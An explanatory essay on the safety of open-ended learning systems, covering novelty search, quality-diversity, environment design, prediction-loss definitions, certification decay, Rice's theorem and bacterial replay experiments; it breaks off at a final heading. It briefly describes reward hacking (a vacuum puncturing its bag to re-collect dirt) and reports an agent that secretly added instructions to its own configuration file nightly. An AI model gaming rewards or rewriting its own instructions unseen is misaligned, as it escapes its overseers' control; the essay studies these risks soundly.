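# Predicting and Steering Open-Ended Learning Systems: The Safety Questions

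## What an open-ended learning system is

An open-ended learning system is a program that keeps producing new things and has no final goal at which it would stop. These things, called artifacts, may be tasks, training environments, agents, images, programs or research papers. In most machine learning, by contrast, an engineer chooses a measure of success in advance, such as the share of photographs that a classifier labels correctly, and an algorithm adjusts the classifier until the measure stops improving. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) call this directed search in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. In what they call open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions under which varied results keep appearing. The underlying algorithm can be evolutionary or of any other kind.

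Some researchers are interested in open-ended learning mainly because research itself seems open-ended. For many years, the field was unsure of the potential of deep neural networks, so a program meant to do that sort of research would have to retain ideas long before anyone could score them properly.

### One maze, two kinds of reward

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tried both kinds of search on the same problem. A simulated robot, driven by a small neural network, had a fixed time to get from one point in a maze to another. An evolutionary algorithm improved the networks by repeatedly scoring them and copying the high scorers with random changes. In the directed version, the score depended on how close to the goal the robot finished. In the open-ended version, it depended instead on how far the robot finished from where other robots had finished. All other settings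 were identical.

The harder of Lehman and Stanley's two mazes has dead ends that run close to the goal. Directed search solved it in 3 of 40 runs, no better than the 4 of 40 solved when scores were assigned at random. Rewarding novelty solved it in 39 of 40. Under directed search, a robot stuck in a dead end beside the goal already has a high score, and any descendant that backs out towards the real route finishes further away, so it scores lower and is selected against. Under the novelty score, ending up in that dead end is no longer rewarded once a few robots have finished there.

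The novelty score is an average distance. For a robot that finishes at point $x$,

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest finishing points among the current robots and an archive. The archive holds earlier robots whose own novelty passed a threshold when they appeared.

When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs and directed search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference. A robot could now finish somewhere new by wandering across the empty space outside, without learning anything about mazes. Novelty search also still needed the goal, because someone had to check each robot against it to know when to stop the run.

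### The search loop

Systems in this field produce very different things but work in similar ways. *EvoMaestro* (2026) lists four stages common to existing systems in which a language model evolves programs: keeping a database of candidates, selecting parents, writing a modified program, and evaluating it. The result then goes back into the database. It helps to treat filtering and storage as separate stages too, because designers make separate choices about them.

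The designer first supplies a seed, the artifact from which everything else descends. *Agentic Architect* (2026), a framework for evolving processor designs, treats the seed as an explicit setting alongside the objective, the hardware budget and the workload on which candidates run. Then the loop begins:

1. Pick a parent from the archive. The designer sets how strongly high scores count. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026), a search for rules on what a language model should drop from its working memory, weighted score at 0.7 and recency at 0.3. In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code, every agent in the archive keeps some chance of becoming a parent, however poor its score.

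2. Generate a variant. Classical evolutionary algorithms change the parent at random (mutation) or splice two parents together (crossover). In newer systems a language model reads the parent's code and writes an edit. The designer chooses the model, the size of edit to ask for and the other examples to put in the prompt. In *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (2026), for instance, the prompt includes two "contrast solutions" from outside the parent's lineage, meaning its chain of ancestors, so that the model sees strategies the family has not tried. *EvoX* (2026) hands part of this step to the machine, which revises its own rules for choosing parents, edits and examples during the run.

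3. Filter out the failures. This is a pass-or-fail test, and usually a cheap one. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps only agents that compile and can still edit code, since no others could continue the process. The cache study ran candidates through a staged test, and by its own estimate the early stages cut computing costs about eightfold compared with testing everything in full.

4. Score or judge what is left. For programs, the designer writes an evaluation function that executes the candidate and returns one or more numbers. Where no such function exists, a person or a model has to judge.

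5. Store the result. The designer decides whether the archive takes everything that passed the filter, only what is novel enough, or only what beats an existing entry.

6. Repeat, or stop. The loop in *MadEvolve* (2026), which evolves algorithms for cosmology, ends when it reaches a target score, uses up its iterations or stagnates.

According to *EvoMaestro*, existing systems run this loop with no person in it. Designers therefore influence them almost entirely through settings fixed beforehand. Because the archive feeds step 1, if a bad filter or score lets a faulty artifact into the archive, the fault can turn up in descendants many generations later.

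### Quality-diversity search

Quality-diversity search collects many different solutions, each good of its kind. An archive that keeps only the highest scores soon fills with near-copies of one solution. The best-known quality-diversity method is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) describe in full in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user picks a measure of performance and a few dimensions along which solutions may differ, then divides the space they define into cells, or niches. Each niche holds only the best solution found for it so far.

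Their running example is the design of robots, with speed as performance and height and weight as dimensions. A small grid might look like this partway through a run (the speeds, in metres per second, are invented):

| | Light | Medium weight | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| Medium height | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Tall | 1.1 | 1.4 | empty |

At each step the algorithm picks an occupied cell at random, modifies its robot, and measures the height, weight and speed of the offspring. Suppose the offspring is tall and heavy, with a speed of 0.5. The algorithm adds it to the table because its cell is empty, even though it is slower than every robot already there. Suppose the next offspring is short and light, with a speed of 2.0. Only one robot in the table is faster, but it occupies the same cell, so the algorithm discards the new one.

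Slow robots are worth keeping partly because their descendants may be fast. In an experiment with small neural networks, Mouret and Clune traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen networks in the grid and found that the lineages had often passed through many distant regions of it. MAP-Elites also beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm at finding the single best network, even though that was the conventional algorithm's only objective. Mouret and Clune labelled the paper a preliminary draft with data subject to change, so the exact margins deserve little weight. MAP-Elites also needs many evaluations, which Mouret (2018) lists as its main drawback in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*.

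The dimensions the user chooses limit the kinds of novelty the search can find. A grid of height and weight, for example, has no separate cell for robots that can swim. Once the search has filled every cell it can reach, it can only replace the robots in those cells with better ones.

### Environments that keep pace with the learner

Some open-ended systems generate the problems and leave a learning agent to produce the solutions. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave this approach its name. The developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as a maze in which the blocks can go anywhere, and an algorithm sets those parameters to suit the agent's current ability. Placing blocks at random rarely yields anything like a wall. Placing them so as to minimise the agent's reward yields mazes with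 no way through. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent (the antagonist) next to the one that is meant to learn (the protagonist), and rewards the maze generator for the gap between them:

$$\text{regret} = U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{protagonist})$$

where $U$ is the reward an agent collects in that maze. In an impossible maze both agents fail and the gap is zero, so the generator gains only from mazes that one agent can solve and the other cannot yet.

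*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses a simpler rule that scores a level by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on that level. The score is zero for levels the agent always or never solves and highest for levels it solves half the time.

Neither rule is a complete solution. PAIRED's antagonist only approximates the best possible play, and *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that current estimates of regret fail to identify the challenging levels, especially in larger environments. The learner can also limit results. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents stagnate or get worse over long runs, and that stabilising the learner improved results without changing the rule that picks the levels.

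### From artificial life to language models

Before any of these methods existed, researchers in artificial life wanted to reproduce the unending inventiveness of biological evolution in a computer. They built simulated worlds where the only goals were to survive and replicate. In Tierra, from the early 1990s, self-copying programs competed for shared memory, and evolution produced parasites and then parasites of those parasites. But Lehman and Stanley note that Tierra and similar systems all struggled to keep producing anything new. Their answer, novelty search, dropped the simulated world and rewarded novelty directly. Later systems such as POET evolved obstacle courses together with the agents that had to cross them.

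The current wave began when *Evolution through Large Models* used a language model to write the mutations. *Agentic Architect* traces the idea from there to FunSearch, which used it to make advances in mathematics, and then to AlphaEvolve, which extended it to code in general. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) continues this history to agents that rewrite themselves. Language models helped with the old problem that most new things interest nobody. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* that because these models have learned from a large amount of human writing, they can both vary artifacts sensibly and pick out the ones a person would want to pursue.

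### How open-ended current systems are

Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness relative to an observer, the person or model watching the system's output. Later artifacts must keep getting harder to predict for an observer who stops learning, but seeing more of the history must still improve the observer's predictions. Few systems meet both conditions for long. Hughes and colleagues cite AdA, an agent that learned in a simulated 3D world with 25 billion task variants, where novelty began to level off after about a month of training. They expect that POET would stop producing novelty once its agents could cross every terrain its parameters allow.

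The loops built on language models have tighter limits. *EvoX* searches for the best final score within a fixed number of evaluations, so its purpose is directed search, even if its archive and diverse examples come from the open-ended tradition. The Darwin Gödel Machine can rewrite its agents but not the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. In *Position*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and they place today's self-modifying agents on a continuum between static models and fully open-ended ones. Nearly all the evidence about safety comes from systems with a benchmark and a budget, so how far it applies to a search without them is partly guesswork.

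### What can go wrong

Ecoffet and colleagues divide the dangers into three kinds, as Ortega and Maini proposed in 2018, and illustrate them with a robot vacuum cleaner. A specification problem is a gap between what the designer wanted and what the optimisation actually rewards. If the vacuum earns reward for collecting dirt, it may learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt over and over. Raising the score without doing what it was meant to measure is called objective exploitation, or more often reward hacking. A robustness problem appears when conditions change. For example, the vacuum might break a vase, an object it never encountered in training. An assurance problem arises when the people in charge cannot understand the vacuum's control policy or switch it off safely.

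Open-ended search makes the specification problem harder to avoid. In directed search, the explicit incentives, meaning the selection pressure written into the program, are usually a direct translation of the goal. Ecoffet and colleagues write that in open-ended search they are often a speculative guess about which pressures will lead to good results. In the maze experiment, for example, Lehman and Stanley hoped for robots that could navigate, but rewarded robots for finishing somewhere new. Finishing somewhere new usually required navigating the maze while the outer walls were in place, but not after two of them were removed.

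A search meant to run indefinitely raises three questions. The first is whether anyone can predict its output. Sheth and colleagues think unpredictability is built in, because a search with foreseeable results would not count as open-ended. The second is whether designers can steer the search. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the incentives and must accept whatever products emerge. The third is whether people can understand what the search produces well enough to judge it. Hughes and colleagues point out that if they cannot, the system also stops being open-ended for them, because studying its past output no longer helps them predict what comes next.

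## Why continual novelty makes later output hard to forecast

Hughes and colleagues also write their two conditions for open-endedness in symbols. After the first $t$ artifacts the observer is in a state $M_t$, which is simply everything learned so far, and uses it to predict some later artifact $X_T$. The prediction loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures how far wrong the prediction turns out to be. The system shows novelty if

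$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

In words: after every later artifact comes, sooner or later, another that an observer frozen at step $t$ predicts even worse, on average over the chance events in the system. The system is learnable if

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

so that every extra stretch of history lowers the expected loss on every artifact still to come.

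Television static fails the first condition because, once the observer has learned that all patterns are equally likely, later frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching to an arbitrary new channel, each switch may surprise the observer, but the second condition fails because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

The observer also chooses the loss, which determines which features of an artifact count. Hughes and colleagues imagine a research student who follows another laboratory's papers, ignoring the font and studying the methods. They require only that the observer choose the loss without knowing the system. Otherwise, an observer could ignore the system's output and be surprised by artifacts that the observer made up.

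The novelty condition has been compared to "potential surprise", an idea that Shackle brought into economics in 1949, which describes how surprised a person would be by an outcome if they still saw the world as they do today. A team that reviews a system only once, before it starts running, is in that position, unlike anyone who keeps watching it.

### Seeing ahead and keeping up

Suppose the expected loss is half a bit for every step between the last artifact the observer saw and the one to predict:

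$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] = 0.5\,(T-t) \text{ bits}$$

A loss in bits is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the observer gave to what actually happened. One bit corresponds to a probability of 1/2 and five bits to 1/32. A very simple system behaves this way. Imagine a program that grows by one line at each step, where the new line is of a common kind 89% of the time and of a rare kind 11% of the time. Each line then costs about half a bit to guess. An observer who has read version $t$ knows the first $t$ lines and has to guess only the rest. The expected losses, in bits, are:

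| Last version seen | Version 20 | Version 110 | Version 1,010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 55 | 505 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| 100 | – | 5 | 455 |
| 1,000 | – | – | 5 |

The loss rises along each row, so the system is novel, and falls down each column, so it is learnable. An observer who stays ten steps behind always has a loss of 5 bits, whether at version 20 or version 1,010. The definition limits how far ahead an observer can predict from a fixed point, but it doesn't settle whether an observer who keeps reading new versions can keep up.

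Some open-ended systems become harder to forecast over time, even at a fixed lag. If line $n$ adds $0.05n$ bits of loss, each line is harder to guess than the one before. Both conditions still hold, but the loss for an observer ten steps behind grows from about 8 bits at version 20 to 53 bits at version 110. A loss of $1 - 2^{-(T-t)}$ bits also satisfies both conditions, yet it stays below one bit however far ahead the observer looks. An engineer who knows only that a system is open-ended therefore knows very little about how fast forecasts get worse, and has to measure the loss at a fixed lag to find out. Hughes and colleagues suggest testing open-endedness by how well people predict a system's output, and the same experiment could provide this measurement.

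The growing program is also extremely dull. Its lines are biased coin tosses that nobody deletes, and that is enough to meet the definition.

Both conditions refer to an endless future, which no real observer has. Hughes and colleagues therefore add a time horizon $\tau$ and call a system finitely open-ended if it stays open-ended up to $\tau$. In their example, a person reading Wikipedia in a sensible order keeps finding new articles surprising and earlier ones helpful until their memory is full. They then forget the definition of a derivative and can no longer follow the article on the chain rule.

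### From novelty to unpredictability

Sheth and colleagues adopt this definition and argue that it makes open-ended systems intrinsically unpredictable. Their argument starts from an assumption about the loss: a lower loss means that the observer gave the artifact a higher probability, as is the case for common losses such as cross-entropy. By the novelty condition, an observer who has stopped learning will always meet a later artifact with a higher expected loss. Sheth and colleagues conclude that there is always a later artifact to which the observer gives a lower expected probability:

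$$\forall t<T,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(X_T)] > \mathbb{E}[P_{M_t}(X_{T'})]$$

A system that produces scientific discoveries illustrates the danger. Most of its discoveries may be benign, but a few may help someone make a dangerous biological agent, and nobody can tell at the outset which will appear.

The assumption that a higher loss means a lower probability holds for a single prediction but not for averages. Suppose the observer always gives the actual artifact 10 a probability of 0.5. The expected loss is then 1 bit and the expected probability is 0.5. For artifact 20, suppose that in 60% of cases the observer gives the actual outcome a probability of 1, and in the other 40% a probability of 1/16. The expected loss rises to $0.4 \times 4 = 1.6$ bits, so artifact 20 is harder to predict by the definition, but the expected probability also rises, to $0.6 + 0.4/16 = 0.625$.

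The expected loss can rise sharply while the expected probability barely falls, because the logarithm heavily penalises outcomes that were given very low probability, whereas those outcomes have little effect on an average of probabilities. If the 1/16 shrinks towards zero, the expected loss grows without limit, but the expected probability never drops below 0.6. A system can therefore meet the novelty condition forever even if an observer who stopped learning long ago still predicts 60% of its output exactly.

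The argument is easy to correct by leaving out probabilities and using only loss. Loss is probably the better measure for safety, since the rare artifact that everyone misjudged is the one to worry about. But the corrected conclusion only restates the novelty condition, and it still applies only to an observer who has stopped learning.

### Predicting details and predicting properties

Sheth and colleagues then infer that unpredictability limits anyone's ability to anticipate harm. This takes a further step, because surprise and harm are different. A beginner playing a grandmaster at chess can predict who will win without being able to predict the grandmaster's next move.

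Hughes and colleagues describe something similar in the game of Go, where the program AlphaGo won with moves that human professionals would have been very unlikely to make. They then imagine an oracle that knows perfect play and tries to predict only how often AlphaZero, a later program, will beat it. The oracle would never find anything novel, but a professional who tried to predict AlphaZero's moves would be repeatedly surprised.

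How hard an artifact is to predict depends on whether an observer wants to predict all its details or only a property of it. The details are the exact text of a program or the position of every block in a maze, while a property might be whether the program deletes files or whether the maze has a way through. Anyone who could predict all the details could work out the property, but the property may be easy to predict even when predicting the details is hopeless. For a yes-or-no property, an observer can always keep the loss at one bit by answering "50%". One bit is small next to the 505 bits in the table, but an observer who can only answer "50%" when asked whether an artifact will hurt someone knows nothing about the answer. Predictable output can also be harmful, as when the robot vacuum keeps puncturing its own bag after the first week, when everyone expects it to.

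Sheth and colleagues partly answer the chess example. The beginner can forecast the result because the grandmaster is trying to win. Similarly, a fixed reward in reinforcement learning is a reason to expect high-reward behaviour, but open-ended search has no fixed reward on which to base a forecast.

A designer can still forecast some properties of the output indefinitely, because the program either builds them in or tests for them. The Darwin Gödel Machine's filter ensures that it never stores an agent that cannot edit code, however strange its agents become. A maze generator that can only place blocks will never produce a maze with a lake in it. A designer can forecast harmlessness this way only if someone can write a test for it, which is often hard.

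### Safety certificates that stop holding

Sheth and colleagues also give a formula for the way a safety judgement can go out of date. Let $h(X) \ge 0$ be the harm an artifact does. The risk of artifact $X_T$, as estimated by an observer at time $t$, is

$$R_t(X_T) = \mathbb{E}[h(X_T) \mid M_t]$$

and the observer certifies the artifact if this is no more than some threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if

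$$\exists\, t<T<T':\quad R_t(X_T) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(X_{T'}) > \epsilon$$

Both risks in this condition have the same subscript $t$, so the observer who certifies the earlier artifact already estimates at step $t$ that the later one is too dangerous. Suppose the threshold is 0.01, and an engineer at step 100 puts the risk of artifact 110 at 0.004 and that of artifact 500 at 0.03. This is a failure under the formula, but the engineer has predicted it. The sensible response is to issue a certificate that expires well before step 500 and then reassess the risk.

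A worse failure is one that the observer does not foresee:

$$\exists\, t<s<T:\quad R_t(X_T) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_s(X_T) > \epsilon$$

In this case, the engineer estimates the risk of artifact 500 at 0.004 at step 100 and, having seen much more, at 0.2 at step 490. Sheth and colleagues have a broader worry that a system will drift away from what its evaluators examined, which seems to depend on this second form.

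If the engineer's estimates are well calibrated, such a reversal should be rare. A calibrated estimate is the average of the estimates that might later replace it, and none of those can be negative, so an estimate of 0.004 leaves at most a 2% chance of a later revision to 0.2 or more. But to be calibrated, the engineer must assign sensible probabilities to artifacts that nobody has yet imagined. Hughes and colleagues suggest, somewhat imprecisely by their own account, that an open-ended system leaves its observer with Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, which nobody can quantify. If that is right, an honest observer has no value of $R_t$ to report for distant artifacts. This is a stronger objection to long-range certificates than either inequality.

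Novelty alone does not imply either kind of failure, because harm and prediction loss are separate quantities. A search that produces increasingly strange number puzzles on an isolated computer could satisfy Hughes and colleagues' conditions forever while the harm $h$ stays at zero. Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that a parallel formula about alignment needs a notion of human values, which novelty and learnability do not supply. Their case for putting safety ahead of deployment therefore also depends on what a particular system can do and access.

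An agent running on OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf, reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later. This looks more like a failure of monitoring than of forecasting, since a person who read the file each morning would have seen the first new instruction within a day.

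### Rice's theorem

Other arguments apply even to observers with the complete source code and unlimited time. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this result to behaviour in general. It states that any non-trivial property of what programs do is undecidable (*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, 2025). A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, and undecidable if no single algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it. Even "does this program add one to its input?" is undecidable. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016) applies the theorem to the property "harm humans".

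Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the proof with a program that may or may not open a safe, which stands for any forbidden act. For any computation, we can write a program that runs it and then opens the safe. That program is harmless exactly when the computation never finishes, so a perfect checker of harmlessness would also solve Turing's halting problem. One such program searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and opens the safe if it finds one. It is harmless if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth century.

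If a program will ever open the safe, anyone who runs it for long enough will see it happen, but no finite amount of watching can clear every program that never will. For some other requirements, watching can confirm neither a violation nor compliance. If a program must eventually answer every request, for example, an observer can never confirm a violation by waiting, because a program that is stuck looks the same as one that is slow.

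The theorem depends on requiring a checker to handle every possible program, over unlimited time, and always give an answer. Engineers can drop any of these requirements. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* itself notes that formal verification works for highly restricted classes of programs and has been used in safety-critical applications such as train scheduling, but it argues that such restrictions would be useless against a superintelligence.

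A time limit also makes the question answerable, because running a program in isolation for $T$ steps shows whether it opens the safe within $T$ steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must, on some programs, take roughly as long as running them would. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any prediction that arrives before time runs out is wrong. Finite memory also helps in principle, because a program with $m$ bits of memory must repeat itself within $2^m$ steps. With 300 bits, that is already about $10^{90}$ steps, so the bound is of no practical use.

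The most useful compromise for a search is probably to let the checker return "unknown". The checker can then approve only the artifacts it can prove safe, and the search can discard the rest and generate another candidate. This also discards some harmless artifacts, perhaps including the most original ones.

It is unclear how often the hard cases would come up. Pérez-Acle simulated 2.2 million random programs, along with some built to defeat the checker, and concluded that the obstruction comes from adversarial programs rather than typical ones. But language models do not write programs at random, and a search that rewards candidates for passing a checker may drift towards programs that the checker gets wrong.

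Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, extends the argument to systems that rewrite themselves. If we treat "still safe after the next rewrite" as a property of a program, then by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide it for every program. The paper concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting algorithmic guarantee.

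The same paper concedes two points that matter for engineering. A checker can verify one fixed, finite system at one moment, though this may take an enormous amount of computation. Rice's theorem also does not cover properties of a program's description, such as the number of states a machine has. Whether a program's text contains a particular command is another such property, and any text search can check it. A developer needs only to hold back each new version until a checker has examined it, not to foresee every possible rewrite.

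Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes even the general claim. Using a different formalism for machine traits, Fox finds that Rice's theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a given trait, so deciding whether a machine is contained or moral is not necessarily logically impossible. This removes a proof of impossibility but does not provide a method for deciding.

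### Undecidability and open-ended evolution

One theorem ties undecidability to open-endedness directly. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open-Ended Evolution and Emergence*, model evolution as a deterministic program that moves from state to state. A state $S_t$ is adapted to its environment $E_t$ if a short program can recover the environment from it:

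$$K(E_t \mid S_t) \le \epsilon$$

where $K$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that does so. They call evolution strongly open-ended if the complexity of the states keeps growing and never falls back far. Their three measures of complexity give low values to random strings as well as to very regular ones, so the growing program of coin tosses would not qualify.

Hernández-Orozco and colleagues prove that if a strongly open-ended system is adapted infinitely often, no algorithm can compute the sequence of times at which it is adapted, or even get infinitely many of them right. Roughly, the proof starts by supposing that an algorithm could compute the $i$-th time. That algorithm and the number $i$ would then fully describe the time. The algorithm has a fixed length, and for infinitely many $i$ the number itself has no pattern, so these times contain hardly any structure beyond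 a fixed amount. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues also show that a state is about as complex as the time at which it first occurs. The adapted states would therefore keep dropping back to low complexity, which strong open-endedness rules out.

Nobody can therefore compute a complete timetable of adaptation. But the system is still an ordinary program, so anyone can find its millionth state by running it for a million steps. The theorem also does not rule out bounds that hold for every state. For example, if the rules confine all organisms to a grid, an observer can predict that they will stay on it.

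The proof assumes a deterministic, computable system with infinitely many possible states. A deterministic system with finitely many states must eventually repeat one and then cycle, and Hernández-Orozco and colleagues leave such systems to other work. Their only example of strong open-endedness, adapted from a model by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, is not computable, because running it would require solving Turing's problem. The theorem thus describes what a computable system of this kind would be like, but the paper gives no example of one. The paper also defines open-endedness by growing complexity, whereas Hughes and colleagues define it by an observer's growing loss, so the result does not automatically apply to their definition. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to every adequate measure of complexity, but they mention an existing algorithm that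 seems to contradict this.

Every search on a real computer has finite memory and a finite budget, so strict undecidability does not apply to it, but a weaker obstacle may. For some processes, the only way to learn the state at step one million seems to be to compute every step before it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram called these processes computationally irreducible and believed they were why complex systems are so hard to model.

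Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this view on cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each update according to a fixed rule and the state of their neighbours. *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* reports that irreducible automata can become predictable when described at a coarser level. *Prediction* (2010) highlights their result for rule 110, an automaton that is irreducible cell by cell but relatively simple when coarse-grained. It also gives a more familiar example, the roughly $10^{25}$ molecules of air in an office. The path of any one molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the temperature of the room is easy to forecast.

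Coarse-graining helps with safety only if the coarse description still includes the details that would show the harm. The average score of a thousand evolved programs might stay steady while one of them contains a line that deletes a user's files. A forecast of the average would not reveal that line, so someone would still have to check the program itself.

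## How far repeated runs of the same search differ

Researchers can test how predictable a search is by running it several times, changing only the random seed, and comparing the results. The seed is a number that determines the program's random choices, such as which parent it picks next. If ten runs produce similar results, an eleventh probably will too.

Biologists have argued about a similar experiment since 1989, when Stephen Jay Gould imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again. Gould doubted that anything like humans would reappear, and thought nobody could ever do the experiment. Blount, Lenski and Losos (2018), in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, review the small versions biologists have done since. They also note that Gould sometimes described restarting life from identical conditions, so that only chance could change the outcome, and sometimes described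 changing a tiny detail at the start. Changing only the seed of a search corresponds to restarting from identical conditions.

How repeatable a search looks depends on whether its runs are compared by the exact artifact, the kind of artifact or the overall performance. Two runs might produce the same program line for line, different programs that use the same method, or programs that share nothing except their score.

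### Twelve lines of bacteria

The longest replay experiment began in 1988, when Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from one clone. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes how the laboratory moves 1% of each population into fresh medium every day, where it grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample that it can later revive. The populations never mix, so any differences between them come from mutation, natural selection and the chance loss of mutations.

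After more than 65,000 generations, the 12 lines compared as follows. Fitness here means how well the bacteria grow in competition with their ancestor.

| Level of outcome | What the lines have in common | Where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Exact artifact (DNA sequence) | Very little, since two lines rarely have the same mutation | Each line has its own set of mutations, and half evolved much higher mutation rates |
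| Kind of artifact (traits and mutated genes) | Larger cells, faster growth, and mutations in many of the same genes | Only one line can grow on citrate in the presence of oxygen |
| Overall performance (fitness in the usual medium) | All are much fitter than the ancestor, and most have very similar fitness | Small differences in fitness persist |

Blount and colleagues reviewed 51 laboratory studies of 17 species and found broadly the same pattern. Populations that start out identical usually end with similar fitness, but their traits differ more, and their mutations differ more still. There are exceptions, even among small experiments. In one, five populations of algae adapted to air rich in carbon dioxide in two very different ways.

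Repeated runs that perform similarly in one environment can perform very differently in another. Lenski's lines evolved on glucose, but Blount reports that after 2,000 generations, the change in fitness varied a hundred times more between lines on two other sugars, maltose and lactose, than on glucose. Likewise, two runs of a program search with equal benchmark scores could behave very differently on other tasks.

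Such differences can also disappear under new selection. Travisano and colleagues took a clone from each line at generation 2,000, founded three populations from each clone, and let all 36 evolve on maltose for 1,000 generations. The clones began with very different fitness on maltose, but their descendants ended up with similar fitness.

### The line that grows on citrate

The medium in Lenski's experiment contains about twelve times as much citrate as glucose, but *E. coli* normally cannot take in citrate when oxygen is present. For over 30,000 generations, none of the lines could use it. Each had gone through billions of mutations by then, far more than there are possible single-letter changes to the genome. By generation 31,500, a few bacteria in one line could grow on citrate, and that line's population later expanded several-fold.

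The laboratory almost missed the bacteria's ability to grow on citrate. When that line's flask turned unusually cloudy in January 2003, the staff suspected contamination, which had caused every earlier case. Their tests found only what looked like *E. coli*, but they still ended the population and later restarted it from a sample frozen at generation 33,000. The new flask also turned cloudy within three weeks, and this time they tested for growth on citrate.

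Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, asked why the ability to use citrate took so long to appear. It might have needed one extraordinarily rare mutation that could have happened in any line at any time, or a more ordinary mutation that produced the trait only in bacteria that already carried certain others. To find out, they revived bacteria from 16 points in the line's history and let them evolve again, thousands of times in all. If a single rare mutation were enough, the starting point should have made no difference. But the trait reappeared only in populations restarted from generation 20,000 or later. The researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells descended from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations.

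Some mutation had therefore raised the chance of the trait more than 10,000 generations before it appeared. The chance was still very low, and most replays from later generations also failed to produce the trait.

The trait's rarity also depends on how people look for it. In their review, Blount and colleagues mention another experiment in which prolonged, intense selection for citrate use produced new mutants with the ability. A capability that hardly ever appears in an open-ended search may be much easier to reach by selecting for it deliberately.

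A few repeated runs are not enough to rule out an outcome like this. If it occurs with probability $p$ in each run, the chance that $n$ independent runs all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If an outcome has probability $p = 1/12$ in each run, three runs will all miss it 77% of the time, and a developer would need 35 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The estimate of 1/12 is itself very uncertain, because one case in 12 runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 38% for the true rate.

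Replays can also help forecast which lineage will win. In another of Lenski's populations, one lineage died out even though its early clones were fitter than those of the lineage that replaced it. Woods and colleagues restarted evolution from four of these early clones and found that the eventual winners were more likely to produce mutations with a large benefit. A search that selected parents only by their current score would have favoured the lineage that died out.

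### Why related runs agree

The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris thinks that evolution is much more repeatable than Gould believed, because only a few designs work well and natural selection repeatedly produces them. Sabre teeth evolved at least five separate times. But Blount and colleagues object that nobody knows how many animals faced the same conditions and never evolved sabre teeth, so counting the successes doesn't show how often those conditions lead to them. Even where two species do the same job, they may do it in different ways. Woodpeckers extract grubs from wood with a beak and a long tongue, while aye-ayes (a kind of lemur) use chisel-like teeth and a long finger.

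The clearest trend in the review is that closely related populations evolve in similar ways more often than distantly related ones, probably because they share genes and ways of developing. Yedid and Bell (2002) found a similar pattern in digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Tierra. According to Blount's summary, organisms with no prior history reached many different well-adapted end states that did not repeat, even in a very simple environment, but the range of outcomes narrowed as the organisms accumulated history.

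Runs can agree because they share a starting point, even if the problem has several good solutions. This probably matters for searches in which a language model writes the variants, because every run then draws on what that model learned in training. If ten runs with one model agree, it would be sensible to try a few with a different model before concluding that all such searches end the same way.

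### Forking a search

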